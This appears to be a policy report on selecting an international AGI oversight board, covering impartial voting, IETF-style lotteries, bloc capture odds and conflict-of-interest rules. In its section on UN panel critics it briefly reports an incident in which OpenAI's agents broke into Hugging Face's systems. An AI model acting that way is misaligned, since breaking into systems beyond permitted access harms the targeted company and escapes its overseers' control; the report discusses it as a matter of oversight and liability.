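A case with three experts, X, Y and Z, and two seats illustrates the proof. Suppose Z loses when nobody votes, and X and Y can each either vote for Z or abstain. This gives four possible combinations of votes, and filling two seats in each makes eight wins in total. Z should win in the three cases where somebody votes for Z, which leaves five wins for X and Y between them.

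But X's own vote cannot affect whether X wins. If X wins after abstaining, X must also win after voting for Z, as long as Y does the same thing both times. X's wins therefore come in pairs, and so do Y's. Both totals are even, so they cannot add up to five, and the rule is impossible.

Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, studied a single prize for which everyone must nominate one other person. They showed that no impartial rule can guarantee both that a person whom everyone else nominates wins and that a person whom nobody nominates loses. Tamura and Ohseto (2014), in *Impartial nomination correspondences*, summarise a second, even more restrictive result: an impartial rule that ignores who cast each ballot must pick the same winner whatever the votes are.

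One way around this problem is to let the number of winners vary. *Optimal Impartial Correspondences* (2023) discusses a rule that sometimes selects runners-up as well as the winner, and is impartial when everyone nominates one person. An AGI board could not easily use this rule, because an extra member might change which side has a majority.

The other escape is chance. Alon and colleagues propose a partition mechanism, which works as follows for two groups:

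1. Assign each expert to one of the groups at random.
2. Ignore every vote for someone in the voter's own group.
3. Fill half of the seats from each group, choosing the people with the most votes from the other group.
4. If a group has too few people for its seats, fill the remaining places at random.

Suppose six experts, A to F, are choosing two of themselves, and the draw puts A, B and C in one group and D, E and F in the other.

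| Voter | Votes for | Votes that count |
|---|---|---|
| A | B and D | D |
| B | E | E |
| C | B and E | E |
| D | A and E | A |
| E | A | A |
| F | B | B |

In the first group, A has two votes that count and B has one, so A wins. In the second, E beats D by two votes to one. A's votes could affect only the contest among D, E and F, so A had no reason to vote dishonestly. The drawback is that B loses despite receiving three votes in all, one more than A, because two of them came from B's own group and didn't count. If the draw had put B with D and F instead, B and E would have won.

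With two groups, the winners have on average at least a quarter as many votes as the most popular candidates. The guarantee improves with more seats. For nine seats, the formula that Alon and colleagues use for larger boards gives three groups with three seats each, and the mechanism ignores about a third of the votes. For a single post, *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) introduces a more elaborate version that guarantees half of the top candidate's votes on average, which is the best possible if voters may abstain. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (Cembrano, Klimm and Merino, 2024) extends the guarantee of a quarter to elections that restrict which combinations of people can win, for example by capping the number of winners of each nationality.

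These mechanisms keep individual experts from improving their own chances, but a government is more likely to work through a bloc, whose members can improve one another's chances. With three groups, and with the other 40 experts scattering nine votes each, the bloc could still expect to win about seven of the nine seats. It would lose a seat or two mainly because its candidates might not be spread evenly across the groups.

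Alon and colleagues also proved that protecting against coalitions, even coalitions of two, leaves votes with little influence. A random draw of nine from 60 experts would select members with, on average, 15% as many votes as the nine most popular candidates. No rule that resists coalitions can guarantee more than 15.3%. That limit is for the worst case, and a ranked ballot would often choose much more popular members than a draw would. But the ballot would still give the bloc about three seats, as many as the bloc could expect from a fair lottery.

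## Does random selection from a qualified pool keep governments from choosing?

A fair lottery prevents anyone, including governments, from choosing individual members. If a bloc directs 20 of the 60 experts in the running example, it will get three of the nine seats on average and has a 12.6% chance of a majority. Those odds hold only if nobody can pack the pool before the draw or refuse names after it. A government that can't influence the draw will therefore focus on these two steps.

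The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has used a lottery for decades. Every year it draws ten volunteers, who then choose many of its leaders.

### From criteria to replacements

A lottery for an AGI board would have five steps:

1. The organisers publish the criteria and invite people to apply.
2. They check who qualifies, settle any disputes and freeze the qualified pool as a numbered list of names.
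3. They set any quotas, such as a minimum number of seats for one field or a maximum for one country.
4. They draw names by a method that anyone can repeat, and skip a name that would break a quota.
5. If someone declines or turns out to be ineligible, they draw a replacement from the same pool.

Quotas are useful because a small board drawn at random can lack a skill it needs. If 12 of the 60 experts specialise in computer security, there is an 11% chance that none of them gets a seat. Reserving one seat for that field ensures that at least one does.

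But reserved seats can also help a bloc. Suppose the treaty gives each of nine regions one seat, drawn at random from that region's experts. Five regions have only four experts each, and the other four have ten each. If the bloc's 20 experts make up the whole pool in the five small regions, it is certain to win five of the nine seats, a majority. No real bloc would match this example exactly, but a government looking for influence would start with the smallest regions. Maximums are safer, because a country doesn't gain a seat by having few qualified people.

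### The internet's nominating committee

A nominating committee fills posts on the two bodies that steer the IETF's technical work, the Internet Engineering Steering Group and the Internet Architecture Board, and chooses some trustees and directors. Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood set out the rules in *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*. People have at least 30 days to volunteer for the committee, but current members of the bodies it helps fill cannot volunteer. The president of the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, appoints a chair, who runs the random draw among the volunteers but does not vote on candidates.

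*Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) gives volunteers three ways to qualify. They must have attended three of the last five meetings, in person or online; served as chair or secretary of a working group in the last three years; or written or edited at least two of the organisation's published documents in the last five years. Staff can check all of these against records, so nobody has to judge how good a volunteer is.

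An AGI board would find the qualified pool harder to copy than the lottery. The UN panel's criteria included outstanding expertise, and whoever decides which experts are outstanding can keep people out of the pool. A count of published papers would leave less room for judgement, though it would miss researchers whose employers keep their work secret.

### A draw that anyone can repeat

The committee uses a method that Eastlake (2004) describes in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*. Its random numbers come from public lotteries that have not yet taken place when the organisers announce them. For the 2026 draw, the chair named lotteries in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia, according to IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026). The calculation then went as follows:

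1. Sort each lottery's numbers from smallest to largest, and join them all into one string.
2. Add a counter to the string and put the result through a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a long and seemingly random number.
3. Divide that number by the number of people on the list. The remainder plus one is the position of the person selected.
4. Remove that person from the list, raise the counter by one and repeat.

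IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) gives the lottery numbers and the result of every division used to select from 168 volunteers, so anyone with the list of volunteers can check the draw. The first division left a remainder of 20, so the 21st person on the list, Luis Contreras of Telefónica, was selected first.

Eastlake considers government-run lotteries a good source of randomness because they take place on time and are hard to rig. He adds that anyone who did rig one would almost certainly do it for the prize money. That assumption is reasonable for a standards body but weaker for an AGI board, because a government might value a majority on the board far more than a jackpot.

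Using lotteries from several countries helps only if the draws are timed correctly. A government that rigs the first of four lotteries gains nothing, since it can't predict how the later numbers will change the result, but one that controls the last lottery can work out which numbers would seat its own experts and then produce them. The organisers should therefore end with a lottery that no member government controls, or hold several draws at the same moment.

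The list also has to be final before anyone knows the numbers. Adding or removing one name changes the number in every division, and so can change every person selected. If an official could rule on five disputed names after the lotteries, there would be 32 possible lists, each with its own result. In the running example, there would be about a 99% chance that at least one of them gave the bloc a majority, and the official could find respectable reasons for choosing it.

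Eastlake proposes leaving disputed people on the list and never renumbering it. If the draw picks someone who turns out to be ineligible, the organisers skip that person and go to the next name. In 2025, following comments from the community, the committee's chair moved the lotteries to after the deadline for challenging the list, according to IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025).

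Administrative mistakes are still possible. In July 2026 the chair announced that the period for challenging the results had ended without a challenge, but the same message invited challenges until 22 July. Nobody seems to have minded, but on an AGI board, a government that disliked the result could use such a mistake to demand another draw.

### Two seats per employer

No more than two of the ten voting members may have the same primary affiliation, which usually means the same employer. In 2026, four of the first ten people drawn worked for Huawei, as did the 11th. The chair kept the first two and skipped the other three, so Huawei got two seats instead of four.

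The draw favoured Huawei only because the company had many people in the pool. The IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025) lists 192 people for the previous year's draw, 30 of whom gave Huawei as their affiliation. Without a cap on seats per company, a company with 30 names in a pool of that size has about a 19% chance of winning more than two of ten seats.

A cap on seats per employer restricts companies better than it restricts governments, which can employ people through many organisations. The 2025 list included three people from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one from the US Department of Defense and one from the National Security Agency, which is part of that department. It also included nine from China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company. There is no sign that any of them took instructions about the committee's work. But a government that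 wanted more than two seats could send volunteers from several agencies, companies and universities.

The cap also depends on someone deciding which organizations count as the same employer. In 2026 the chair had to treat several Huawei companies with different legal names as one. The public list gave only a first name and an initial for each of the British agency's three volunteers, presumably for security reasons. Outsiders could repeat the arithmetic of the draw but could not easily check who these three were.

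### The chance of a majority

The standard formula for drawing without replacement, called the hypergeometric distribution, gives the chance that a lottery produces a majority for the bloc. Suppose the bloc directs D of the 60 experts. The chance that exactly k of the nine members are its own is:

P(k) = C(D, k) × C(60 − D, 9 − k) ÷ C(60, 9)

C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r people from n. The first term counts the ways to choose k of the bloc's experts, and the second counts the ways to fill the remaining seats from the others. Dividing their product by the number of possible boards, about 14.8 billion, gives the probability.

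If the bloc directs 20 experts, there are 15,504 ways to choose five of them and 91,390 ways to choose the other four members. Multiplying the two gives about 1.4 billion boards, or 9.6% of the total. The chance of six or more seats adds 3.0 percentage points, so the bloc's chance of a majority is 12.6%.

| Experts the bloc directs | Seats it can expect | Chance of at least 4 seats | Chance of at least 5 seats | Chance of at least 6 seats |
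|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 60 | 1.5 | 3.4% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |
| 20 of 60 | 3.0 | 34.2% | 12.6% | 3.0% |
| 30 of 60 | 4.5 | 76.4% | 50% | 23.6% |

If the board requires two-thirds for its main decisions, a lottery gives the bloc the four seats it needs for a veto about a third of the time. If an academy proposed two names per seat, the bloc could expect five seats. In the simplest kind of election, it could win all nine if the other 40 experts failed to organise. A lottery limits the bloc much more than either of these methods, and it doesn't require the other experts to coordinate.

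But 12.6% is an uncomfortable risk for a board that might decide whether to stop an AGI project. If the organisers redraw all nine seats five times, the bloc has about a 49% chance of getting a majority at least once. An election by ranked ballot would give the bloc roughly three seats every time.

### Getting into the pool

The bloc can improve these odds most easily by changing the pool. If it secures the extra criterion from the earlier example, which removes half of the other 40 experts, its chance of a majority rises from 12.6% to 50%. Checking the draw would not reveal this, because the draw itself is as fair as before.

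A government can also add people to the pool. The bloc has an even chance of a majority on a board of nine when there are as many directed experts as independent-minded ones, which it could achieve by adding 20 people to its original 20. Duke makes a similar calculation for the internet committee, where a majority is six of ten seats. With 300 legitimate volunteers and no limit on members from the same employer, an attacker would need 365 volunteers of its own for a better than even chance of control.

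Qualifying used to take three trips of about five days each. Duke points out that since the IETF began counting online attendance, an attacker can qualify someone at no financial cost by logging in to three meetings over at least eight months. One person could also register under several names. Duke still considers the change worthwhile because it also brings in more genuine volunteers, which makes a takeover harder, and because a surge of strangers would alert the community months before the draw.

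Government influence might be harder to spot because it would look like ordinary science policy. A state that funded doctorates and hired researchers would increase its share of an AGI pool, just as it would increase its share of an electorate.

A larger pool is therefore a good defence. In the example, a bloc needs 20 recruits to match 40 independent experts, but matching 2,000 would take a recruitment programme large enough for other governments to notice. The eligibility criteria should be as broad as the work allows, and the body that rules on disputed eligibility should not answer to the member governments. For the internet committee, the organisation's staff check attendance records, and its leadership can investigate suspicious volunteers.

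### Refusing names after the draw

Governments will probably ask for a right to refuse people whom the lottery picks. If they can refuse without limit, they can keep refusing until the lottery picks people they want, just as they could with an academy's nominees.

If the bloc knows which experts are its own and refuses only the others, and the next name drawn replaces each expert it refuses, its chance of a majority grows quickly.

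| Refusals allowed in total | Chance that the bloc gets a majority |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6% |
| 1 | 19.4% |
| 3 | 35.9% |
| 6 | 61.7% |
| 9 | 81.4% |
| No limit | Certain, and it can take all nine seats |

Even three refusals nearly triple the risk. A safer rule would give governments no refusals but let them submit evidence to an independent body, which could exclude an expert only for a reason in the published criteria. It would also have to cover indirect refusals, such as denying a selected expert a visa or security clearance.

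A government could also pressure experts to decline. Under the original method, anyone can continue the calculation to see who is next on the list. In a draft revision of his method, Eastlake (2024) points out that a person who declines can in effect pass the seat to someone whose name is already public. A government would then know which expert to pressure and who would get the seat.

His optional remedy is a new miniature draw for each seat that someone declines. Before the first draw, the administrator fixes a secret random number and derives a series of hash values from it for any later draws. An AGI board could also base the replacement draw on the results of another public lottery. That would take a few more days, but nobody, including the administrator, would know the replacement in advance. The organisers do not need a new draw when they skip someone because of a quota or an eligibility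 rule, since that person had no choice about being skipped.

### What if the lottery misses the best people?

A lottery's most serious weakness is that it treats everyone in the pool as equally suitable. If three of the 60 experts are clearly better than the rest, there is a 61% chance that none of them gets one of the nine seats. If the UN had drawn its panel at random from all the applicants, even Yoshua Bengio would have had only about a 1.5% chance of a seat.

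Random selection can pass over the best experts, and how much that matters depends on what the board does. If it needs nine competent people who can question a lab's safety claims and refuse to be rushed, the difference between the best expert and the 50th may matter less than whether a government chose them. If it has to settle technical questions that only a few people understand, leaving those people out is a serious drawback, even if the board is more independent. Stricter criteria would make it less likely that they are left out, but would also shrink the pool and give more power to whoever applies the criteria.

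Another objection is that random selection is undemocratic, because nobody votes for the people chosen. Italy's voters rejected a lottery for the judges' council in a 2026 referendum, although it would have stopped the factions from deciding who got a seat.

But judges would also have lost the chance to pick someone they trusted or vote out someone they didn't, and a judge chosen by lot could still have joined a faction afterwards. Losing the vote matters more for a council that represents judges than for an AGI board, where experts are there to give their own judgement, not to represent other experts.

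### Drawing the selectors instead

One reply to the objection about quality is to pick the selectors by lottery and have them choose the members. The IETF does this. The ten people it drew in 2026 must choose others to fill 14 leadership posts, including six on the Architecture Board and seven on the Steering Group, according to IETF's *NomCom 2026–2027*.

The drawn volunteers have time to compare candidates properly. Under the IETF's timetable, nominations close in October, interviews run into November and the committee sends its choices for confirmation in early December. Committee members are ineligible for any post that their own committee fills, but volunteers who were not drawn remain eligible. Yingzhen Qu, one of six people the previous committee picked for the Architecture Board (IAB, 2026), had been on that committee's list of volunteers.

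Drawing selectors does not by itself reduce the bloc's chance of control, and it can give the bloc more seats if it wins control. If the lottery picks nine selectors from the 60 experts and they decide by simple majority, the bloc again has a 12.6% chance of controlling the vote. A bloc that controls the selectors can fill all nine board seats, while a bloc that wins a majority in a direct lottery gets between five and six on average.

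A higher voting threshold reduces this risk but makes it easier to block candidates.

| Votes needed from nine selectors | Chance that the bloc can appoint anyone it likes | Chance that the bloc can block any candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 34.2% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 63.8% |

Drawing more selectors is a better solution. A board may need to be small to make decisions, but the group that chooses it can be larger, and luck matters less in a larger draw. If the lottery picks 25 selectors from the same 60 experts, the bloc's chance of winning a simple majority falls to 1.0%. The selectors would need time for the work and some protection from lobbying, but their job would last only a few months, so a government would have less time to find out who can be persuaded.

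The selectors could still favour their friends or former students. A lottery makes it hard for candidates to know in advance whom to lobby, but lobbying can begin once the selectors' names are public. The internet committee forbids campaigning by candidates and keeps its discussions confidential, which makes lobbying harder but also makes it harder for outsiders to check its reasoning.

The committee must also send one name for each post to a separate confirming body for approval. If that body rejects the candidate, the committee must choose someone else. Kucherawy and colleagues expect the confirming body to explain a rejection to the committee, but they set no limit on how often it can reject candidates. This arrangement is tolerable at the IETF because the IETF's own leaders and related boards do the confirming. If member governments had the same power over an AGI board, they could undo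 the effect of the lottery.

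## Which ties to frontier labs should disqualify an expert, and do such rules work?

A current job at a frontier lab should disqualify an expert from voting on an AGI board, and so should lab shares that the expert can't sell. For most weaker ties, it is enough to publish them and require recusal when the board discusses that lab. Evidence from American drug committees links some financial ties to more favourable votes, though it can't show that the ties caused them.

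Conflict-of-interest rules also help determine who qualifies for a lottery, which is the stage where a lottery is easiest to manipulate. Whoever decides which ties disqualify an expert can exclude people without rejecting any of them by name. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency used such a rule to remove scientific advisers who held its research grants.

### Eight ties and five tools

Besides recusal and cooling-off periods, a board has three main tools: disclosure (reporting a tie, privately or publicly), divestment (selling a financial interest), and exclusion (keeping the expert off the board).

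| Tie | How it could affect an expert's judgement | Suitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The lab pays the expert and decides on promotions. | Exclusion while the job lasts, then a cooling-off period |
| Shares, including unvested ones | A strict ruling could make them less valuable. | Divestment, or exclusion if the expert can't sell |
| Consulting | The expert may hope for another contract. | An end to the contract before appointment, then recusal from that lab's cases |
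| Research grants | The expert's students and equipment may depend on the money. | Public disclosure and recusal from that lab's cases |
| Free computing or early access to models | The lab can withdraw it and stop the expert's research. | Public disclosure, and computing that the board pays for |
| Confidentiality agreements | The expert may know of a danger but have promised not to mention it. | Disclosure, and exclusion unless the lab signs a waiver |
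| Job prospects | The expert may go easy on a possible employer. | A cooling-off period after leaving the board |
| Donors who also fund labs | The board's own budget may depend on an investor in the labs. | Public disclosure of amounts and conditions |

A rule that experts must sell their shares in a lab can be hard to follow. Companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. Someone who resigns to join a board usually loses the unvested shares but keeps the rest. If the company isn't listed on a stock exchange, the former employee may need its permission to sell, so the lab could decide whether the expert can comply with the rule.

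The money an expert has at stake in a lab can be large compared with a board member's pay. Suppose an expert owns shares in a lab worth $2 million, and delaying a new model would reduce the lab's value by 10%. The delay would cost the expert $200,000, which gives them a reason to vote against it even if the lab never mentions the vote.

Free computing is easier to miss because no money changes hands. A disclosure form that covers only income won't show that a professor's next three papers depend on a lab's servers.

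Recusal works best when a board judges one lab at a time and few members have ties to that lab. It works badly for general safety standards because they affect every lab, so an expert with shares in any lab would have to sit out much of the board's work.

Recusal can also change who has a majority. In the running example, a fair lottery gives the bloc three of the nine seats on average. If four of the other six members recuse themselves, the bloc outvotes the remaining two. The bloc therefore gains from complaints against other members, even unjustified ones. The board could require five votes however many members are present, but then a few recusals could halt its work. A better solution is to draw substitutes from the qualified pool.

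### Disclosure at the UN

The UN panel relies mainly on disclosure. A June 2025 draft resolution only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest. The resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in August makes disclosure compulsory, at nomination and throughout the term, but leaves out those three adjectives. A candidate who sincerely believes that a shareholding doesn't affect their judgement might therefore not report it.

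The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures, and it doesn't specify what should happen when a member reports a conflict. It bars employees of the UN system from the panel but allows employees of AI companies. The limit of two members per affiliation stops one company from dominating, but five labs with two members each could have a quarter of the seats.

Part of this gap exists because governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the panel, according to Tony Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. They instead adopted a vague resolution with no process for writing the panel's rules of procedure. On the international panels for climate change and biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides those rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Copying that arrangement would settle who writes the rules, but it would also let governments decide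 which scientists have conflicts of interest.

According to the United Nations biographies, at least five of the 40 members work for companies that develop AI:

- Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at the software company Salesforce and a professor at Stanford.
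- Andrei Neznamov, the Russian nominee to whom Ukraine objected, works for Sberbank, which develops its own language models.

Google DeepMind and Meta are frontier labs, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* identifies Barral as a senior director. Senior staff often own more shares than junior staff, but the biographies don't list anyone's shareholdings.

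Secretary-General António Guterres described the members as "independent of any government, company, or institution" when he presented the list, according to the United Nations transcript. That is true only in a narrow sense. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. A member who works for a company can keep that promise and still want the company to do well.

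There is a reasonable case for including them anyway. The panel surveys research and has no power to stop a project, so one member's bias can do only limited damage, and people inside the labs know things that outsiders don't. But on an AGI board with nine votes, the same five people would have a majority.

### Critics of the UN panel's independence

In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues argued that the panel's first report had failed to establish that the panel was independent. They noted that the report contained no declarations of individual members' interests, and compared this with the practices of three other international bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization (WHO) discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps disclosures confidential, but a standing committee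 reviews them.

Tucker and colleagues favour the medicines agency's approach, along with a standing committee and rules on recusal. One drawback of full publication is that some good candidates won't want strangers to know what their families own. A board could protect some privacy by publishing only the company's name and a broad range for the value of the shares.

Their article also raises two problems that declarations of interest would not solve. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but the panel itself relies heavily on evidence from developers. An expert who owns no shares in a lab may still have only the lab's test results to go on. Researchers can also be attached to their own theories without being paid for them, and according to the article, the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas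 of some of the panel's most prominent members.

The critics disclosed that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and that the critics' research group receives money from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. The main benefit of disclosure is that readers can take such ties into account.

Three of them returned to the subject in October, after the UN panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the brief treated the break-in mainly as a failure of the model, when it should have concentrated on OpenAI's oversight. They also wanted more attention to legal liability and listed the panel's "structural opacity" among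 their concerns.

The brief's emphasis is weak evidence of bias towards labs. Barral's and Nickel's employers compete with OpenAI and might gain from a harsh verdict against it, though they might also dislike a precedent for holding labs liable. Members with no company ties who have long worried about losing control of AI could have chosen the same emphasis. The resolution has no recusal rule, so it doesn't settle whether employees of OpenAI's competitors should have worked on the brief.

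A separate dispute concerns the panel's donors. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Byline Times, 25 September) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies the panel had assessed. According to the headline, which names OpenAI and Anthropic, the UN acknowledged "conflicts", but that one word doesn't establish which ties the UN meant or whether it thought they had affected the panel's work.

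At least one of the panel's four donors, the Omidyar Network Fund, has a publicly recorded link to a lab. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet, quotes a disclosure by The Guardian that the Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic. The disclosure doesn't give the size of the investment.

Neither declarations by individual members nor recusal would deal with a donor's stake in an AI lab, because the donor's money supports the whole panel. A philanthropic investor may, however, care much more about its charitable aims than about one shareholding. The UN could refuse money from anyone who invests in AI labs, but the panel's other three donors are governments, so it would then depend entirely on governments unless it found new donors. An AGI board could avoid this choice if its treaty fixed each member state's contribution several years in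 advance.

### What the EU rule leaves open

The EU panel has a stricter rule on employment. Under the European Commission regulation, members can't, during their two-year term, be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule covers far more employers than the frontier labs, since a small company that sells AI software to hospitals is also a provider. The EU's AI Act also counts public bodies as providers if they develop AI and put it into service under their own name, so a government lab isn't automatically exempt.

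However, the rule covers only a few kinds of tie. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the Commission's October 2024 consultation draft required experts to have no conflict of interest at all. The final version requires independence from AI providers, so working for a think tank or a copyright holder doesn't automatically disqualify anyone.

The narrower rule is easier to apply. Almost every expert has some interest that could look like a conflict, so an absolute ban would have let the Commission exclude nearly anyone. The AI Act also specifically requires independence from providers. But the final wording leaves out several important ties.

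The regulation has no cooling-off period before or after serving on the panel, so an expert could resign from a lab on Friday, join the panel on Monday and return to the lab two years later. The expert could also keep any shares. Members must declare interests that people might reasonably think compromise their independence, including those of close family, but they don't have to sell them.

Research grants are less clear because a company usually signs its grant agreement with a university, so the professor who spends the money may have no contract with the company. Free computing often comes with terms that the researcher accepts personally, which might count as a contract. If so, the Commission would have to decide whether the contract could affect the expert's independence.

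| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Job at a lab | Allowed with disclosure, up to two members per employer | Not allowed during the term |
| Consulting for a lab | Allowed with disclosure | Not allowed if it could affect independence |
| Shares in a lab | Allowed with disclosure | Allowed with a public declaration |
| Grants and free computing | Allowed with disclosure | Unclear, and may depend on who signs the contract |
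| Earlier or later job at a lab | No cooling-off period | No cooling-off period |
| Publication of members' interests | Not required | Required |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | None in the resolution | Possible dismissal |

The Commission takes remaining conflicts into account when it assigns tasks, so it can deal with some of them case by case. For example, it could keep a member who owns shares in a lab off an evaluation of that lab's model. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide, identifies and manages conflicts.

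The AI Office and the research centre both belong to the Commission, which can also dismiss members. If the Commission wanted to remove an expert it found inconvenient, it could interpret that person's ties strictly and be more lenient with others. Public declarations make this harder, because outsiders can compare how it treats members with similar ties. Outsiders can't make that comparison at the UN.

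### Do financial ties change how experts vote?

The most detailed evidence comes from committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medicines. Members vote on questions such as whether a drug is safe and effective, and they report their financial ties to the companies concerned. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers 1,379 members who cast 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

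She compared the votes of members with different kinds of ties with the votes of members with none. The results are in odds, the chance of a vote for the drug's sponsor divided by the chance of a vote against it.

| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with no ties |
|---|---|
| To the sponsor only | 1.49 times as high |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times as high, which could easily be chance |
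| Membership of an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 times as high |

If a member without ties had a 50% chance of supporting the sponsor, a member with odds 1.49 times as high would have a 60% chance, and a member of the sponsor's own advisory board would have an 83% chance.

A few such members could affect a close decision on an AGI board. If nine members vote independently and each is equally likely to vote for or against a lab, the lab has a 50% chance of winning. If three of them are instead as biased as the members tied only to the sponsor, the lab's chance rises to 58%. If they are as biased as the advisory board members, it rises to 77%.

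Exclusive ties are the most relevant here, because a lab's employees normally work for one lab. A professor with small grants from four competing labs may be less of a concern than a consultant to one of them. But the drug committees judged one company's product at a time, so the study doesn't rule out that people with ties across an industry favour the industry as a whole. That bias could matter when an AGI board considers a rule that every lab opposes.

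It is also hard to tell whether the payments changed advisers' votes, because a company may choose advisers who already think highly of its drugs. Excluding them would still reduce favourable votes, but it would also remove a sincere point of view. However, the FDA was already keeping out some people with serious conflicts, so the study may understate how much conflicts would sway votes if everyone could take part.

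An earlier study is somewhat reassuring. In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (2006), Lurie, Almeida and colleagues recounted the votes without members who had conflicts. The margins would often have been less favourable to the drug, but the majority wouldn't have changed at any of the meetings they analysed.

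Neither study tests whether a committee with strict rules makes better decisions than one with lenient rules. They give good reason to worry about exclusive ties but much less guidance on how to handle them. Public trust is another reason for strict rules. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a panel's report, however competent the panel is.

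### Letting lab experts speak without voting

A board can hear from people with conflicts of interest without giving them a vote. The WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) does this when it assesses whether something causes cancer. Under IARC's 2019 rules, a working group of independent scientists writes the assessment. IARC may also bring in "invited specialists", who have important knowledge but too serious a conflict to be members. They can join the discussions, but they can't draft text describing or interpreting the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation.

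This rule would suit an AGI board. A lab's engineer could explain how a safeguard works and answer questions, then leave the room before the members deliberated. The board would still get the engineer's knowledge, and the engineer wouldn't have to give up a career.

The specialist may still influence the result. The cancer agency relies on public evidence, so its members can check what a specialist tells them. But a lab's most important test results may be secret, so the engineer could be the only person in the room who has seen them. The board would therefore also need its own technical staff and the right to demand the underlying data for them to examine.

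Two existing models limit industry's role in other ways. When the UN was designing its panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommended a separate advisory council for industry, with seats for both small and large companies. It also reported a suggestion to let up to three experts with industry ties join each working group. The EU panel can hold a hearing with companies and other interested parties if at least three members ask for one. The list of participants and the conclusions are public.

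Publicity is particularly useful because a lab could tell a board one thing in private and its investors another.

### How many experts would strict rules exclude?

Applying the EU rule to the 40-member UN panel gives a rough idea of how many experts it would affect. The five members who work for AI companies would have to leave either their jobs or the panel. The rule might also affect another six: four who founded or run smaller companies, one who is chief scientific officer of a company he helped to found, and one who leads work on a public language model in Singapore. Whether these six could stay would depend on what their organisations supply and whether they still have contracts with them. In all, the rule would affect five to 11 members, or 13% to 28% of the panel.

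The loss of eligible experts would be greater among younger researchers. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, 71% of people who completed an AI doctorate in the United States or Canada in 2022 took a job in industry, and 20% went into academia. In 2011, about 41% went into each. "Industry" includes many companies that aren't frontier labs, so a ban on frontier lab employees would exclude far fewer people than a ban on everyone who works for an AI company.

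A ban on former employees would exclude even more people, including those who left a lab because they disagreed with it. A cooling-off period would let them qualify later, but its length is hard to set because someone who left two years ago may have little loyalty to the lab but has probably never worked on its latest systems.

Which experts a rule excludes matters more for the question of government control than how many it excludes. Suppose an AGI board draws its nine members by lottery from the 60 experts in the running example, after excluding everyone with ties to a lab.

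| Who has ties to labs | The bloc's experts left | Other experts left | Bloc's chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 40 | 12.6% |
| Half of each group | 10 | 20 | 10.4% |
| 4 of the bloc's 20 and 24 of the other 40 | 16 | 16 | 50% |

If ties are equally common in both groups, strict exclusion halves the pool but makes the bloc slightly less likely to win a majority. In the last row, the bloc's experts mostly work for state institutes and don't need lab funding. Excluding experts with lab ties then gives the bloc an even chance of a majority, although the rule doesn't mention governments and its proposers may be sincere.

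This is a good reason to exclude people only for the strongest ties and use recusal for the rest. It's also a reason to publish how a proposed rule would affect the pool of experts, by country and type of employer, before anyone adopts it.

### The American ban on grant holders

A government can use a conflict-of-interest rule to reshape a group of advisers, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did. In October 2017 its head, Scott Pruitt, announced that scientists with EPA grants could no longer serve on its advisory committees. He argued that people who depended on the agency's money couldn't give it independent advice.

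The principle was reasonable, and it is also why a lab's grant to a professor is a concern. But the ban made university researchers choose between a grant and a committee seat, while exempting people whose grants went to state, tribal or local government agencies. It also didn't apply to scientists who worked for companies the EPA regulated, so a chemical company's toxicologist could serve on a committee without giving up their job.

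Researchers who study pollution are the most likely to hold EPA grants, so the ban removed relevant expertise. The grants were poor evidence of loyalty to the agency's leadership, because scientists had won many of them in competition and under earlier administrations.

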